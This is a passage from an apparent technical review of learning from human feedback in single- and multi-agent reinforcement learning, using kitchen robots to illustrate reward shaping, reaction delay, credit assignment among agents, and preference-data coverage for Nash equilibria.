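GUIDE nevertheless went back to treating feedback as a reward. Zhang and colleagues compute each step's reward as

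r = r_human + r_task

and the agent learns to maximise the discounted sum. A +1 when the soup reaches the right table therefore also raises the value of the earlier decision to pick it up, even if the supervisor wasn't watching at that point. TAMER can't do this, because it doesn't count later judgements. Addition also works with almost any existing reinforcement learning algorithm, and it lets a task's own reward correct a person's mistakes.

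Knox and Stone argued in 2009 that human feedback and task rewards contain different information and should be treated differently. They hoped to rely on human feedback early and on the task's reward for fine-tuning, and they studied how to combine the two in a follow-up, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. Simply adding the two signals is risky because an agent that adds up future praise may get more reward from collecting praise than from completing the task.

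### When praise is worth more than finishing

Suppose the supervisor gives the runner +0.2 at every step while it carries a plate, because it looks busy. Delivering the plate earns 10 and ends the task. The runner could also circle the dining room with the plate forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth

0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99² + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20

which is twice what delivering earns. At a discount factor of 0.98, circling is worth 0.2/0.02 = 10 and the two are equal. Below 0.98, delivering wins. The distance to the table doesn't change this threshold, because the runner collects the same +0.2 a step on the way to the table as it does while circling.

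A designer could lower the discount factor, but the runner would then also give less weight to all other later rewards. Lowering the praise to under 0.1 a step would work too, if the supervisor kept to that limit reliably. Arumugam and colleagues describe a similar failure in their patrol task. They argue, without running the experiment, that an ordinary reinforcement learner with a positive reward at each corner of the room would stay at one corner and keep collecting it.

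Potential-based shaping (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) avoids the problem by calculating the bonus differently. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that might represent how close the plate is to being served. A step from s to s′ then earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the task's reward.

Suppose the potential is 1 when the runner is at the dining-room door and 2 when it is beside the table, with a discount factor of 0.99. Walking from the door to the table earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = +0.98, and walking back earns 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01. A runner that starts at the door and walks back and forth forever collects bonuses with a discounted total of −1. A runner that starts at the door, walks to the table and delivers the plate, after which the potential is 0, collects 0.98 + 0.99 × (0 − 2), which is also −1. The bonus totals are now equal, so the reward of 10 for delivery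 makes delivering the plate the better choice.

The discounted bonuses add up to the same total on any route from the same starting point. Each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s′) once that next step is discounted, leaving only minus the potential of the starting point. (This assumes that potentials are bounded and that the potential is 0 when the task ends.) The bonuses can help the agent find a good policy sooner, but they can't change which policy is best.

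Adding the supervisor's feedback directly to the reward gives no such guarantee, because the supervisor may reward a robot for moving toward a goal without penalizing it equally for moving back. The supervisor could rate situations rather than actions ("how close is this plate to being served?"), and using those ratings as potentials would restore the guarantee. But if nobody has written a reward for delivering food, all policies start out equally good and potential-based bonuses leave them equally good, so the supervisor could not teach the robots anything. Potential-based shaping is suited to speeding up the learning of a goal that the task already rewards.

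GUIDE's mazes were that kind of task, and they also had some protection against endless loops. Each step carried a 1-point penalty and ratings went no higher than +1, so the agent could never gain reward overall by wandering. Each episode also ended within 15 seconds. The kitchen supervisor's robots have neither safeguard, so GUIDE's good results with plain addition aren't a reason to trust that method in the kitchen.

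### Reaction delay

All four rules require matching each judgement to the action it refers to, but people take time to react. Matching was easy in the Tetris experiment because the agent placed less than one piece a second, and Knox and Stone told trainers to wait until a move was complete before judging it. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to rate single actions.

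For fast tasks, Knox and Stone spread each judgement over recent steps. They start with a probability distribution for a person's delay, and give each step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the person was reacting to something in that step. They assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and for the car they treat every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

Warnell and colleagues used a much wider window, from 0.2 to 4 seconds, and trained their network to minimise

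w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

for each action in the window, where w is the action's share of credit. At two decisions a second, a window of that length would cover seven or eight of the runner's decisions, and all of them would move towards the same judgement.

They also compared this window with a distribution that Knox and Stone suggested, in which most delays are under a second. Agents learned better with the wide window, though the comparison was small, with nine trainers in one group and eight in the other. The trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. The wide window assigns just over half of its credit to that period, while the narrower distribution assigns only about 1 percent.

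GUIDE's raters give a value at every moment, so instead of using a window, it assumes a constant delay and applies a fixed shift for each game. This is simple, but it depends on getting the shift right. Suppose the kitchen supervisor reacts after exactly one second, flicking the slider each time and letting it return to 0. The runner makes a wrong turn and then corrects itself.

| Time | What the runner does | Feedback after a 1-second shift | Feedback after a 2-second shift |
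|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | Lifts the soup off the counter | 0 | -0.6 |
| 4.0 s | Turns towards the wrong table | -0.6 | +0.8 |
| 5.0 s | Turns back towards the right table | +0.8 | 0 |

With a shift of two seconds, the software penalises the runner for picking up the soup and rewards it for the wrong turn. More feedback would not help, because the software makes the same mistake each time. The supervisor's judgements were all correct, but the error in the training data behaves like rater bias.

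A wide window is safer here, but it can still reinforce errors. The +0.8 would apply equally to all three actions. If the runner did something different before each good turn, the undeserved praise would be spread thinly over many actions. But a correction always follows an error, so wrong turns would keep getting a share of the praise for correcting them. Arumugam and colleagues saw something similar with their Deep TAMER agent. The credit windows of successive judgements overlapped, and the agent ended up alternating between turning left and turning right.

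Deep COACH pairs each judgement with the action a fixed number of steps earlier, then gives less and less credit to the actions before that. With the setting Arumugam and colleagues chose, the action just before the paired one gets 35 percent as much credit, and the one before that gets 12 percent. They also slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react, which is sensible in a simulator but impossible in a real setting such as a busy restaurant.

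### What the GUIDE study found

Fifty people taught GUIDE's agents by hovering a mouse over a scale to rate their behaviour continuously, and each person received $20. In bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction, and its reward was the number of pins it hit. In Find Treasure, the agent searched a maze it could only partly see. Hide-and-seek used the same kind of maze, but the target was a scripted hider that moved.

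Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, both run without human feedback. GUIDE is built on DDPG, so comparing the two shows what the feedback added. They also compared it with an improved Deep TAMER that could handle continuous actions. In the mazes, they included an expert-written reward that encouraged the agent to explore until the target came into view and then to get closer. They regarded this as an upper bound on what a human rater could achieve.

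GUIDE had clear advantages only in the mazes, where it matched the standard algorithms in half the training time. Its success rate there was up to 50 percent higher than Deep TAMER's and up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's. It is unclear whether these two figures describe all fifty people or only the 15 with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests, because the paper gives them while discussing both groups. Across all fifty people, the lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 percentage points.

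Part of the benefit seems to have come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, agents taught by the 15 top scorers uncovered the Find Treasure maze faster than DDPG agents. The gap closed later in training as both learned to search well. This fits the idea that human feedback helped mainly by getting the agent to the treasure often enough for it to learn from the task's own reward.

The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret. GUIDE's agents received the task's reward as well as the feedback, while the Deep TAMER agents learned from the feedback alone. The raters also used a continuous scale for GUIDE and a few discrete values for Deep TAMER. So the study doesn't show that feedback works better as a reward than as a label to predict. Testing that would require giving both methods the same ratings and task reward.

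Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on each person's ratings while that person was still rating, then used the model in the person's place. They held out one run in five to check that the model wasn't just memorising. Like TAMER's Ĥ, the model predicts the person's ratings, but GUIDE adds those predictions to the task's reward, whereas TAMER uses them to choose actions directly.

The evidence that this stand-in works is thin. Zhang and colleagues show examples of its ratings on new runs and judge them reasonable, but they don't report a comparison in which training continued with the task's reward alone. Training still used that reward alongside the stand-in, so the improvement in the second ten minutes can't all be credited to the stand-in. In their follow-up work, Ji and Chen say that live ratings are often too noisy and inconsistent for a model to learn them accurately.

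Some people were much better teachers than others. Before the training sessions, everyone took six short tests, including reacting to a change of colour, predicting where a moving ball would go and recognising rotated shapes. People with higher scores tended to train better agents, and the tests of mental rotation and of fitting shapes together were the best predictors. The paper gives the overall correlation as 7.522, with a p-value of 0.001. A Pearson correlation can't be greater than 1, so this is a mistake, which also appears in the conference version. The correlation may well be positive, but its size is unknown.

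*CREW* (2024), which describes the software platform GUIDE ran on, gives some further support. It reports on agents that 50 people trained with the improved Deep TAMER. People with higher test scores again tended to train better agents in every task, though the link was clearly significant only in Find Treasure.

GUIDE's results depended less on who was teaching than Deep TAMER's did. In both mazes, more of the fifty people trained an agent to a given success rate with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. In hide-and-seek, people with faster reactions trained better agents, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their feedback lined up better with the actions it was about. If so, some apparent teaching skill may come from having a reaction time that suits the fixed one-second shift in feedback. Measuring each person's delay before training and shifting their feedback by that amount would be a simple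 way to test this.

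## Dividing one judgement among several agents

The cook plates a bowl of soup while the runner stands idle against the wall. The supervisor likes the look of the soup and pushes the slider to +1. The simplest option for the software is to give both robots the full +1. That strengthens plating soup, as the supervisor intended, but it also strengthens standing against the wall. The runner is then free-riding, which means collecting reward for a teammate's work.

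### How shared praise rewards idling

The damage depends on the learning rule, and a runner trained with TAMER is highly vulnerable. Suppose it predicts feedback of 0.2 for waiting and 0.1 for picking up a plate, so it waits. With a step size of 0.1, the +1 for the cook's soup raises its prediction for waiting to 0.28. The runner keeps waiting as long as the cook keeps earning praise.

A runner trained with COACH does better, because praise that doesn't depend on its actions cancels out on average. Praise for the cook therefore shifts the runner's policy at random but doesn't teach it to be lazy.

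The cancellation fails if the runner always takes its most probable action, as in Deep COACH. If that action is waiting, the runner always waits, and every +1 makes waiting more probable. The cancellation also fails if the runner affects the cook's work. An untrained runner may bump into the cook whenever it moves, so the supervisor sets the slider higher when the runner stands still, and the runner learns to stand still. The supervisor's ratings are accurate in this case, but the runner never gets the practice that would make it useful.

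Using random variation in agents' actions to work out each agent's contribution takes more feedback as the team grows. Suppose eight robots contribute equally and independently to a supervisor's rating. For any one robot, seven-eighths of the variation in the rating comes from the other seven. It therefore needs about eight times as many ratings to learn the effect of its own actions as precisely as it would alone.

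### Asking what would have happened otherwise

One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it made. If G is the team's score, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i doing a default action)

Let the score be 1 if there is soup on the counter and 0 otherwise, and let the default action be standing still. If the cook had stood still, there would be no soup, so the cook gets 1 − 0 = 1. The runner was already standing still, so replacing its action changes nothing, and it gets 1 − 1 = 0.

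The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so if the other agents' actions are fixed, any change in agent i's action that raises its difference reward by 0.3 also raises the team's score by 0.3. An agent therefore can't increase its reward by lowering the team's score, and it gets no reward for work that would have been done without it.

Difference rewards don't divide the score into shares, though. If a bowl of soup that reaches a table scores 1, and the cook and the only runner were both necessary, each gets 1 for the same bowl. If either of two runners could have delivered it, removing one doesn't change the score, so the runner that made the delivery gets 0.

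The second term is hard to get from a person. The supervisor saw an evening in which the cook worked and has to imagine one in which it didn't. That is easy if the cook made a bowl of soup, but much harder if it paused for three seconds to let the runner past, since the pause may have prevented a collision or delayed a table twenty minutes later. The supervisor also has to know what the default is. A runner that "does nothing" might stand still or carry on with its previous errand, and the answer can depend on which. A supervisor who can hardly keep up with one imagined alternative per judgement would need eight for a team of eight robots, because each robot needs its own.

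Software can compute the second term if it has a simulator of the kitchen and a rule for scoring the result. It can also use a reward model that takes both robots' actions as input, running it once with the cook's real action and once with the cook standing still. But if the supervisor has never rated a kitchen where the cook stood still, the model's second prediction is a guess.

### Splitting the team's value into a sum

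Value decomposition avoids asking for a counterfactual. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after taking it. For a team, the value depends on everyone's actions at once. The simplest form of value decomposition assumes that it is a sum:

Q_team = Q_cook + Q_runner

Each robot's part of the team's value depends only on what that robot observes and does. During training, the software adjusts the parts so that their sum matches the team's results. Suppose the team's value is 3 when the cook plates food and the runner idles, 2 when the runner clears tables and the cook idles, 5 when both work, and 0 when neither does. If idling counts as 0, the only split that fits gives plating 3 and clearing 2, so the software can learn the split without being told how much each robot contributed.

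This works only if the robots' actions vary separately. If the cook and the runner always work and rest at the same time, the software receives only scores of 5 and 0. Any split of the 5 between plating and clearing then fits the scores equally well, including 5 for plating and 0 for clearing.

A sum also lets the robots act without consulting each other once training is over, because the team gets the highest total when each robot picks the action with its own highest value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used ways to combine the agents' values. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them. QMIX allows other combinations, provided that the team's value rises whenever one agent's value does.

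Some teamwork doesn't fit either version. Suppose a pot of stock takes two robots to lift. If both lift it, the result is worth 1. If only one lifts, the stock spills, which is worth -2. If neither lifts, nothing happens.

| | Runner lifts | Runner leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Cook lifts | +1 | -2 |
| Cook leaves it | -2 | 0 |

In any table made by adding the robots' individual values, the two diagonals have the same total, because each contains every robot's value for lifting and for leaving exactly once. Here one diagonal adds up to 1 and the other to -4, so no individual values can reproduce the table. Even the best available fit can lead the robots to choose the wrong action. If each robot lifts one time in ten, the cook's lifting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (-2) = -1.7 on average, and leaving the pot is worth 0.1 × (-2) + 0.9 × 0 = -0.2. Both robots learn to leave the pot alone, though lifting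 it together is best. QMIX can't represent the table either, because it requires each robot's actions to rank the same whatever the other robot does, and lifting is the cook's better choice only when the runner lifts too.

Value decomposition could solve the soup problem if applied to the supervisor's slider. With enough varied experience, the software would learn that the slider rises when the cook plates soup and doesn't depend on whether the runner idles. But it can only learn which actions affect the slider. If the supervisor never looks at the runner, all the runner's actions get about the same value, so the runner can't learn which ones are better.

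### Comments that name the robot

A person who says "runner, stop waiting by the wall" has already done the credit assignment by naming the agent and the behaviour to change. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on comments of this kind.

Their agents play a version of Overcooked, a cooking video game. Three chefs on a 7-by-7 grid must chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad, and each chef sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. A correct salad earns 200 points, and a wrong delivery loses points (50 according to the main text, 5 according to the appendix).

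Training covers about 25,000 episodes. After every 5,000, it pauses and the software records the chefs at work. A person watches the video and writes a comment, for instance that the red chef should be the one to fetch the onion. GPT-4o, a language model, splits the comment into instructions for particular chefs or for all of them. It then turns each instruction into a reward by choosing a template and filling in the blanks. The onion comment becomes

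r = −(distance between the red chef and the onion)

Other templates reward a particular action, or an object reaching a particular state, such as a tomato being in pieces.

The software adds the new reward to that chef's existing ones and takes a weighted sum, in which older rewards lose weight as new ones arrive. After the chefs train with the new reward, the software checks whether their score on the game's original reward went up. If it did, the new reward gains a little weight, and if it didn't, the new reward loses the same amount, to a minimum of zero.

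Letting old rewards fade is sensible because a template can keep rewarding behaviour that is no longer useful. When the onion is already on the plate, the red chef still gets the distance reward for staying close to the onion. Unlike a potential-based bonus, the distance reward can change which policy is best.

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF in three kitchen layouts with two recipes, running each combination three times. They compared it with IPPO, in which every agent learns its own policy from the shared reward; MAPPO, in which the agents share one policy and a central estimate of the team's value; and methods designed for multi-step actions such as "get the lettuce". M3HF scored higher than all of them in all six combinations, and with the simpler recipe it reached the best possible score in fewer than five rounds of comments.

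They then tested the method with parts removed on the hardest recipe, a lettuce, onion and tomato salad, in a kitchen with a partition that forces the chefs to pass things across.

| Version of M3HF | Average score |
|---|---|
| One comment, at the start of training only | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without sorting or templates | 45.3 |
| Sorting and templates, but no adjustment of weights | 68.7 |
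| Full method | 102.7 |

Much of the benefit came from watching the chefs and commenting again, and another test supports this. Wang and colleagues wrote three sets of extra rewards in advance, such as a bonus for picking up or chopping any ingredient, and trained agents on them with an existing method. The best set reached 94.9 by the end of training, but agents trained this way tended to crowd around the same object, a fault that a person would notice on video. M3HF reached 164.8 after two-fifths of the training. The table gives 102.7 for the same recipe and layout, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so M3HF did better, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

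The tests also don't isolate the effect of sorting by agent, because the version without sorting also lacked the templates. The rise from 45.3 to 68.7 therefore reflects the combined effect of both. None of the three main comparison methods received any human advice. A more informative test would give every chef the same reward from each comment and measure how much worse the team did.

To test bad advice, Wang and colleagues simulated a careless commentator who reported after each round that the chefs had made their salads and had nothing to improve. The chefs' final performance was only slightly below that of ordinary IPPO. This was a mild test, because a comment without instructions gives the language model little from which to build a harmful reward. A confident instruction to the wrong chef would do more harm. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss from bad advice,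 but the bound contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, so the permitted loss may be very large.

A more basic limit is that the protection needs a score that already measures success, because the software judges advice by whether the original game score went up. The kitchen supervisor was hired because nobody had written such a score. The number of full dishes on the right tables could serve as one, but someone would have to count them after every round.

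Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that can watch video. Its comments were vague, such as advice to improve coordination, and helped little. In a five-a-side football simulation, M3HF won more often than the comparison methods. People typically watched the first minute of play and gave advice such as running into space.

In this study, several agents trained together with real comments from people, which is rare. But the feedback was not continuous, because training stopped while the person watched, and each run had at most five rounds of comments. This spares the person from judging several agents in real time, but it leaves the agents to practise their mistakes for thousands of episodes between comments. The paper does not report how many people wrote comments or how much they knew about the method.

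### Marking each agent good or poor

A rater can also mark each agent separately, without writing anything. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this with five simulated unmanned boats defending an island against five faster intruders. The boats could already defend the island about 85 percent of the time. The researchers wanted to teach them habits that a user might want but that the original reward left out.

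The researchers sorted such habits into three types. Intra-agent feedback is about one boat's own conduct, such as staying inside a permitted circle. Inter-agent feedback is about how boats affect each other, such as crossing paths dangerously. Intra-team feedback, which the paper also calls "inter-team", is about how the boats divide the work, such as each taking a different intruder. The types are meant to help raters organise what they see and do not affect the learning.

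After an episode, the rater marks any poor boats and leaves the rest as good. The software treats every good boat as preferable to every poor one and fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. If two of the five boats are poor, one episode yields 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons. If all five are poor, it yields none, because there is no good boat to compare them with. This is a problem early in training, when all the boats may still perform poorly.

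Kim and colleagues compared reward models trained on these marks with reward models trained on judgements of the whole team.

| Habit | Accuracy with team judgements | Accuracy with a mark for each boat |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Not crossing paths | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Taking separate intruders | 84.0% | 94.7% |

Marking individual boats made no difference when the habit was easy to recognise from one boat's path. It helped when the habit involved several boats, because with only a team judgement, the model has to infer which boats were at fault.

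The boats' behaviour improved less than one might expect from these accuracies. After further training with the new reward, the rate at which they satisfied the crossing rule rose from 38.6 to 45.0 percent, and the rates for the other two habits rose from 67.7 to 72.4 percent and from 51.6 to 59.9 percent. The boats defended the island about as well as before or slightly better, but when the researchers gave the new reward too much weight, their success rate fell to zero. Although individual marks produced a better reward model than team-level marks, the researchers didn't train boats on the team-level model, so the study doesn't show whether individual marks also lead to better-performing boats.

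A script written by ChatGPT, not a person, marked the boats by applying a fixed rule to the record of each episode. The same script later measured whether the boats had improved. Only the success rate counts as an outcome measure. The script also labelled 10,000 episodes for each reward model. At up to five minutes an episode, a person could need more than 800 hours to watch that many in real time.

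The researchers simulated an unreliable rater by flipping up to 10 percent of the marks at random, and the models still predicted at least 91 percent of preferences correctly. Random flips simulate noise but not a consistent bias, such as a rater who always blames whichever boat is nearest the collision.

### Learning each agent's reward from comparisons

Preference comparisons have the same problem as the slider when each clip shows the whole team. If the supervisor prefers clip A to clip B, the reward model only has to give A the higher total, without identifying which robot made A better. A cook that did everything right in the rejected clip can therefore lose credit because of the runner's mistake. The problem also arises within one agent's behaviour. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a standard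 reward model spread its scores almost evenly over a clip and missed the moments that mattered.

One response is to keep the team comparison and let the learning method find the split. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Decoding Global Preferences*, do this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which looks for the agents and moments that explain a preference. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, instead build value decomposition into the comparison itself. Their method doesn't fit a reward model first. It uses the fact that values imply rewards:

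r = Q_team(now) − γ × V_team(next)

Here V_team is the value of the situation the team reaches. If a joint action has a value of 5 and leads to a situation worth 4.9, then with a discount factor of 0.99 its implied reward is 5 − 0.99 × 4.9, or about 0.15. The software adds up these implied rewards over each clip and adjusts the values until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the recorded preferences. The team's value is a weighted sum of the agents' values, so fitting it also gives each agent values it can use to choose its actions.

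Bui and colleagues chose a weighted sum partly because a more flexible mix tends to overfit small datasets and partly because the sum makes the fitting problem easier to solve. However, it cannot handle joint tasks like lifting the stock pot. Bui and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in StarCraft battles and in simulated robot bodies with several controllers. Rules or a language model supplied the preferences in a batch, and the agents did not act while they learned. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies value decomposition to agents that act while they learn, but it takes its comparisons from the episodes' own scores, in some cases with help from a language model.

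Another response is to ask for more detail. *DPM*, by Kang, Lee and Yun, adds comparisons between agents, such as which of two units contributed more to a battle. They too used language models to supply the judgements, and they report large improvements in StarCraft tasks with infrequent rewards. Mu and colleagues object that such comparisons assume the agents do similar jobs. A supervisor can say which of two runners was more useful, but it is unclear what it would mean for a cook who can't carry plates to do better than a runner who can't cook.

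MAGPIE gives each agent its own teacher. In a team with a cook and a runner, for example, the cook's teacher watches two clips and says which shows the cook serving the team better, and the runner's teacher does the same for the runner. MAGPIE fits a reward model for each agent, adds the models' outputs together, and trains the whole team on the sum with QMIX. It repeats the questions during training with clips of recent behaviour, so the reward models are updated as the policies change.

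Mu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process ends at a Nash equilibrium. This version changes one agent's policy at a time, keeps the change if that agent's teacher prefers the result, and stops when no teacher prefers any further change. The proof assumes that a teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's expected total reward. This is a strong assumption. A teacher who can always tell whether a change in the cook's behaviour helped the team has already solved the credit assignment problem, including how the team would have done without the change, so the method only has to record the teacher's judgements.

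A Nash equilibrium may also earn less than the agents could get by changing their actions together. Suppose neither robot lifts the stock pot. The cook's teacher compares leaving it with lifting it alone, and rightly prefers leaving it. The runner's teacher does the same. The process stops with a reward of 0, although lifting together would have earned 1. The practical version uses QMIX to search for the joint policy that maximises the summed reward, which would include lifting together, but QMIX can't represent the problem.

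Another of their results shows how errors in the reward models add up. If each of n models is wrong by at most e at any step, the trained joint policy is an equilibrium to within 2ne/(1 − γ), meaning that no agent can gain more than this by changing its policy alone. For two robots, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 4, which is a lot if delivering a plate earns 10. The bound doubles if the number of robots doubles.

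In experiments, MAGPIE performed nearly as well as a version of QMIX trained on the true reward. The tasks included three agents spreading out to cover three landmarks, a stationary "speaker" guiding a mobile "listener", and a simulated phone factory with an agent for each of three production stages. In the landmark task, MAGPIE also kept up with this version of QMIX when there were up to six agents.

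The teachers were hand-written rules that already took much of the teamwork into account. In the factory, the rule for the first stage counted the whole line's finished phones and penalised overflow at the next stage. This may be why removing a term that discourages agents from gaining at the team's expense made little difference. The experiments show that the method can combine good individual feedback, but they do not show that people could provide such feedback.

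MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that learn from team comparisons, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, but this mostly shows that good labels work better than partly random ones. When the individual teachers disagreed about a pair of clips, Mu and colleagues gave those two methods a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by watching a whole team. Three teachers choosing independently at random would disagree about three quarters of the pairs. Real teachers would disagree less often, and a real supervisor would probably label the disputed pairs better than chance.

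Giving each agent a separate teacher also multiplies the work. MAGPIE required 300 comparisons per agent in each round, so three agents needed 900. At two seconds per comparison, one person acting as all three teachers would spend half an hour on each round, not counting the time to watch the clips.

### What has worked with people

Of these studies, only M3HF tested its way of dividing feedback with people's judgements. The boat study, O-MAPL, DPM and MAGPIE used feedback from scripts, hand-written rules, episode scores or language models. Simulated feedback is a reasonable way to check that an algorithm works, but it doesn't require a supervisor to notice which agent did what, which is the step that makes credit assignment hard for them. None of these studies had one person rate several agents while the agents acted and learned.

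For the kitchen, that favours reviewing recordings after service instead of using the slider during it. The supervisor can then name the robot and say what it should have done. The designer should still count the full dishes that reach the right tables, because M3HF's defence against bad advice depends on a score like that.

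## Which joint behaviour the feedback must cover

By reviewing recordings, a supervisor can identify the robot at fault, but only for things the robots did. Suppose the cook and the runner have worked together smoothly for a month, and the supervisor has rated every recording highly. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to score this routine highly. It has no data on what happens when the runner cuts through the cooking area while the cook carries on as usual, so its score for that shortcut is a guess. If that score is too high, the runner will learn to take the shortcut.

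A single learner can deal with gaps in the data by avoiding behaviour that the data don't cover. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite proofs that it can then learn a good policy as long as the preferences cover its best one. They show that this isn't generally true for several learners, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do.

### Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone:

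Nash gap = sum over agents of (the most the agent could earn by changing alone − what it earns now)

The cook and the runner share a reward of 1 if both lift the stock pot, −2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If only the cook lifts, the cook would gain 2 by letting go and the runner would gain 3 by joining in, so the Nash gap is 5. The gap is 0 if both lift or neither does, because neither can gain by changing alone.

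Calculating the gap requires knowing what each robot would earn if it alone acted differently. Recordings of an equilibrium don't contain that information, however many there are.

### How much the data can cover

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measure coverage by following a joint policy through an episode and adding up the uncertainty that the data leave about the reward and the next situation at each step. A small total means good coverage. They apply this measure to three sets of joint policies. The table shows how many action combinations each set contains for a single decision when every robot has five possible actions.

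| Condition | What the data must cover | Two robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | A Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Unilateral coverage | The equilibrium, and every case in which one agent alone departs from it | 9 | 33 |
| Uniform coverage | Every joint policy | 25 | 390,625 |

For a large team, unilateral coverage requires feedback on far fewer joint behaviours than uniform coverage. The number still grows quickly as tasks get longer, because a robot that departs from the equilibrium can reach situations that never arise in equilibrium, where it again has five actions to choose from.

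### Two games that fit the same data

The proof that single-policy coverage can fail uses two small games with abstract actions. The same payoffs arise when the cook and the runner compete for time on a shared battery charger, where each robot can yield or push in. Pushing in gets a robot more time on one kind of charger, but the second kind gives that time to the other robot instead. The table shows the runner's share of the charging time, and the cook gets the rest.

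| Cook | Runner | Runner's share if pushing in works | Runner's share if the charger punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pushes in | Pushes in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yields | Pushes in | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes in | Yields | 0 | 1 |

If pushing in works, each robot does better by pushing in whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to push in. If the charger penalises pushing in, the only equilibrium is for both to yield.

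Now suppose that the recordings show only evenings when both robots yielded and evenings when both pushed in. With either charger, the robots shared the time equally every evening, so a rater comparing two evenings from either robot's point of view has no reason to prefer one. The data contain the equilibrium whichever charger the restaurant owns, but no number of further comparisons of this kind would reveal which of the two behaviours it is.

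Randomising between pushing in and yielding doesn't help either. Let the runner push in with probability p and the cook with probability q. If pushing in works, the Nash gap is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − q). If the charger penalises it, the gap is 0.5p + 0.5q. The two gaps always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Recordings of one robot pushing in while the other yields would show whether pushing in works, and unilateral coverage adds these cases.

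### What the theorems prove

The first theorem generalises this example. For any learning algorithm, there is a game and a dataset covering that game's equilibrium from which the algorithm can't reliably get the Nash gap below 0.5. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean such data fail in most games. The example also depends on the robots having opposed interests. If the cook and the runner share a single reward, a designer can treat them as one agent controlling both robots, and the single-learner result suggests that covering their best joint policy would be enough in principle.

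The second theorem is that unilateral coverage is enough for some algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium. For every joint policy, the algorithm makes a low estimate of each agent's return and a high estimate of the return that agent could get by changing its policy alone. It then picks the joint policy with the smallest gap between the two estimates, summed over agents. Good unilateral coverage keeps these estimates close to the truth around the equilibrium, so at least one good joint policy has a small estimated gap.

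The proof assumes that rewards and changes of situation are linear functions of known features. It also assumes that every agent has its own preference label for each pair of episodes, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is too slow to use. A designer would also need some idea of the equilibrium to collect examples of every one-robot departure from it.

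Unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case, although they describe it as necessary as well as sufficient. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) derived a weaker condition for agents that learn from recorded rewards. Their guarantee can rely on departures that the data cover well and that are close to the best an agent could do alone, rather than on the worst-covered departure. A kitchen designer therefore need not record every bad action the runner might take.

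### What each kind of dataset achieved

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested these ideas in four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three pursuers chase a prey that follows a fixed policy. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target and has to communicate it. In Overcooked, two agents play a cooking game. The researchers generated all the preferences from the tasks' own scores using the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained the agents on a fixed batch of them. There were 9,600 comparisons for Overcooked and 384,000 for each of the other tasks.

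The data mixed episodes from expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, teams of partly trained "rookies", and teams acting at random. The teams with one weaker member stood in for unilateral departures, where only one agent deviates from the expert behaviour. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

| Dataset | Expert : one weaker member : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
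|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | -21.0 | -29.0 | 3 |
| Expert and random | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | -21.0 | -18.8 | 35 |
| With one weaker member | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | -21.0 | -18.8 | 222 |
| All four kinds | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | -21.2 | -18.9 | 239 |

In Overcooked, switching a quarter of the data from expert teams to teams with one weaker member raised the average score from 35 to 222. In Reference, adding random episodes was enough, and adding weaker partners made no further difference. The choice of dataset hardly mattered in Spread. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

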